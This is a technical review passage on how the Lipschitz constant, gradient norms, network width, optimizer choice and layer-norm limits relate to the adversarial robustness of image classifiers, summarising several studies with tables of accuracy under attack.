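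The next table shows how these networks performed under 20 steps of PGD at an L∞ radius of 8/255, with the same penalty strength for all three. An image counts as stable if the attack could not change its predicted class, whether that class was right or wrong.

| Relative width | Clean accuracy | Stable | Stable and correct | Stable but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 21.5% |
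| 5 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 13.1% |

The local constant ranks these networks correctly by stability. The narrowest network has the smallest local constant and slightly more stable predictions than the others, but it has the lowest accuracy under attack because many more of its stable predictions are wrong.

The wider networks also benefited from a stronger penalty. At width 10, tripling the penalty raised the stable share to 72.0% and accuracy under attack to 56.4%. At width 1, the best accuracy under attack at any penalty strength was 48.0%.

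To explain the effect of width, Wu and colleagues prove that, for weights close to their random initial values, the loss gradient is at most of order √(mH), where m is the width and H the number of layers. This upper bound grows with width, but it does not prove that wider networks have larger gradients. The evidence for that comes from their measurements.

### The opposite effect of width

Abuduweili and Liu (2024), in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, found that widening a network lowered its Lipschitz constant. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST using ordinary training. They computed certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1 with interval bound propagation, rather than attacking the networks. The table shows the narrowest and widest networks at each depth.

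| Layers | Width | Clean accuracy | Lipschitz constant | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 94.2% | 76.0 | 86.4% |
| 2 | 512 | 94.4% | 68.9 | 87.1% |
| 3 | 128 | 95.6% | 89.5 | 80.6% |
| 3 | 512 | 96.1% | 81.1 | 81.6% |
| 4 | 128 | 96.5% | 102.5 | 58.2% |
| 4 | 512 | 97.1% | 94.5 | 59.3% |

Across the nine networks tested, which varied in depth and width, a larger constant never went with higher certified accuracy. But the constant explains little of the drop in certified accuracy between three and four layers. From the three-layer network of width 128 to the four-layer network of width 512, the constant rises by 6%, while certified accuracy falls by 21 points. Interval bounds tend to loosen with every layer, so much of this drop may come from weaker proofs rather than from the networks being less robust.

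The ranking also fails when the training changes. Strong weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduced a four-layer network's constant to 40.1 and raised its certified accuracy to 84.1%. A two-layer network trained without weight decay had a constant almost twice as large but a higher certified accuracy, 86.4%.

The two studies of width differ in data, architecture, training and the function whose slope they measure, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they show that width doesn't affect the Lipschitz constant in the same way for all networks.

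### Sampled maxima and layer products

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked the average gradient norm of the scores and two bounds on the Lipschitz constant in the same networks during training. The lower bound is the largest gradient norm over the training inputs, and the upper bound is the product of the layer norms.

The two bounds can grow by different factors during training. In a fully connected network with 256 neurons per layer, training multiplied the sampled maximum by 63 and the product by 66. In a network with 65,536 neurons per layer, it multiplied the sampled maximum by 40 but the product by only 10. Judged by the product alone, the wide network changed far less than the narrow one, but the sampled maximum increased greatly in both.

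On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the gap between the upper and lower Lipschitz bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude. The upper bound, which is the product of the layers' bounds, was already about 10²⁷ before training. For a vision transformer, Khromov and Singh could track only the sampled lower bound, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz bound.

They argue that the sampled maximum is close to the steepest slope in the region around the data. To test this on a ResNet-18, they blended the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest gradients into a million new inputs. The blends had larger gradients than the original images, but less than twice as large. In a two-dimensional example, the sampled maximum was 135.8, a dense search of the whole domain found 144.2, and the product was 389.1.

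This supports using the sampled maximum to follow trends, but the sampled maximum is still not an upper bound. Blends lie between real images, and an attacker can leave that region. The two-dimensional search covered the whole domain, which is impossible for images. Khromov and Singh estimate that evaluating even the sampled maximum once on all of ImageNet takes almost as much computation as training the network.

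Sampled slopes grew during training with both squared-error and cross-entropy loss. A network's gradient size can therefore depend on how long it trained, as well as on its architecture or data, which also complicates comparisons between models.

### Optimizers and layer norms

Layer products are loose bounds, but they can be associated with robustness when the networks are otherwise similar. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) compared three optimizers on seven data sets. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies one step size to all weights, while Adam and RMSProp adapt it to each weight. The networks had similar clean accuracy on each data set.

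Robust accuracy in the table is the average accuracy under Gaussian noise, L2 attacks and L∞ attacks, so it does not measure accuracy under attack alone. Each cell gives the layer product and then this average. All results are means over three training runs.

| Data set | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.80; 78.0% | 5.75; 65.6% | 6.21; 63.5% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3.83; 78.0% | 8.12; 67.6% | 5.11; 71.3% |
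| CIFAR-10 | 26.81; 63.2% | 28.70; 57.7% | 37.75; 56.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.41; 55.7% | 41.87; 45.3% | 41.71; 47.6% |
| SVHN | 22.65; 69.1% | 30.45; 65.6% | 28.31; 65.4% |
| Caltech101 | 18.53; 71.4% | 26.20; 55.0% | 45.84; 53.2% |
| Imagenette | 23.99; 67.6% | 28.55; 58.9% | 27.11; 58.0% |

SGD has the smallest product and the highest robust accuracy on every data set. In 19 of the 21 pairs of optimizers on the same data set, the optimizer with the smaller product has the higher robust accuracy. The exceptions are Adam and RMSProp on SVHN and Imagenette, where their robust accuracies differ by less than one point.

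The size of the difference in the product poorly predicts the size of the difference in robustness. On CIFAR-100, Adam's product is only 4% larger than SGD's, but its robust accuracy is 10.4 points lower. On SVHN, Adam's product is 34% larger, but its robust accuracy is only 3.5 points lower.

Liang and Huang found that layer norms fail to predict robustness when the training objective changes. They trained four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 with four methods of reducing layer norms, then applied AutoAttack in the L∞ norm with a radius of 1/255, because accuracy was practically zero at 4/255. In all 16 combinations of architecture and method, accuracy under attack was 1.8 to 17.0 percentage points lower with the method at its strongest setting than without it.

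Moderate limits on the weights sometimes improved robustness. Limiting the singular values of a ResNet-18's layers to 1.5 raised its accuracy under attack from 37.0% to 43.2%, while a limit of 0.5 lowered it to 35.2%. Liang and Huang suggest that strong limits make it harder for a network to become flat around the data while remaining accurate.

They also compared ordinary networks with networks trained by three adversarial methods. The adversarially trained networks were far more robust at a radius of 8/255, yet their layer norms were similar or larger, particularly for ResNet-18 and SENet-18. This may be because these architectures normally apply batch normalization after each convolution, which cancels any rescaling of the convolution's weights. The convolution's norm alone is then a poor guide to the network's slope.

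A published network with orthogonal convolutions, whose layers each have norm at most 1, showed an even clearer reversal. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.4% at an L∞ radius of 8/255, while the best networks of the time kept 59.5%. Part of this gap arises because the network's bound is in the L2 norm, while the attack is in L∞.

### Separating association from cause

Training for robustness changes many properties of the gradient at once, so comparing finished models cannot show which property matters. One is how steady the gradient's direction is. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) measures this as the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradients at slightly perturbed copies, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was 0.98 to 1.00 for robust models, 0.85 for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and 0.64 for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

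Robust and ordinary networks also differ in where the gradient is large within an image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues correlated the log of the loss gradient's size at each pixel with the log of the edge strength there. The correlation was −0.44 for the ordinary Swin transformer and +0.57 for both the penalized and the adversarially trained one. This correlation therefore separates robust from ordinary networks about as clearly as gradient size does, but it doesn't separate the two robust networks from each other.

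*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that the mean gradient norm on CIFAR-10 varied more from batch to batch in a vision transformer (a relative variation of 0.345) than in a DenseNet-121 (0.268) or a ResNet-18 (0.247). This suggests that a small sample gives a less precise average for some architectures than for others. The figures measure variation in the gradient norm, not its size, and higher variation is not evidence of lower robustness.

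Confidence is another confounder, because rescaling the scores changes gradients without changing any decision. Dividing the margin's gradient by the margin would remove this effect. Abuduweili and Liu acknowledge that robustness also depends on the margin and leave its role to future work.

Experiments that change the gradient directly give better evidence of causation. The gradient penalty, for example, raised the Swin transformer's accuracy under attack, although it also lowered the network's curvature.

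Ma and colleagues isolate the effect of the slope by analysing a simpler case, a linear model, in which the average gradient norm and the Lipschitz constant both equal the length of the weight vector w. If the model fits the data perfectly, its mean squared-error loss under L2 attacks of size ε is exactly ½ε²‖w‖².

In the example, the input has three frequency components, one of which is always zero in the data. The weight on this component has no effect on the clean loss, but an attacker can exploit it. Gradient descent left that weight at its small initial value of 0.02. Sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam, reached almost the same clean loss, but its loss under attack was 14.6% higher, which corresponds to a weight of about 4.3 on the unused component.

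Their experiments with neural networks show a similar pattern. Noise in the lowest of ten frequency bands lowered accuracy by about the same amount whether the network was trained with SGD, Adam or RMSProp. Noise in higher bands had little effect on the SGD networks but could greatly reduce the accuracy of the others, as noise in the middle bands did on CIFAR-100. Removing more than half of the frequency components from the training images had little effect on clean accuracy, so ordinary training puts little pressure on a network to limit its sensitivity to those components.
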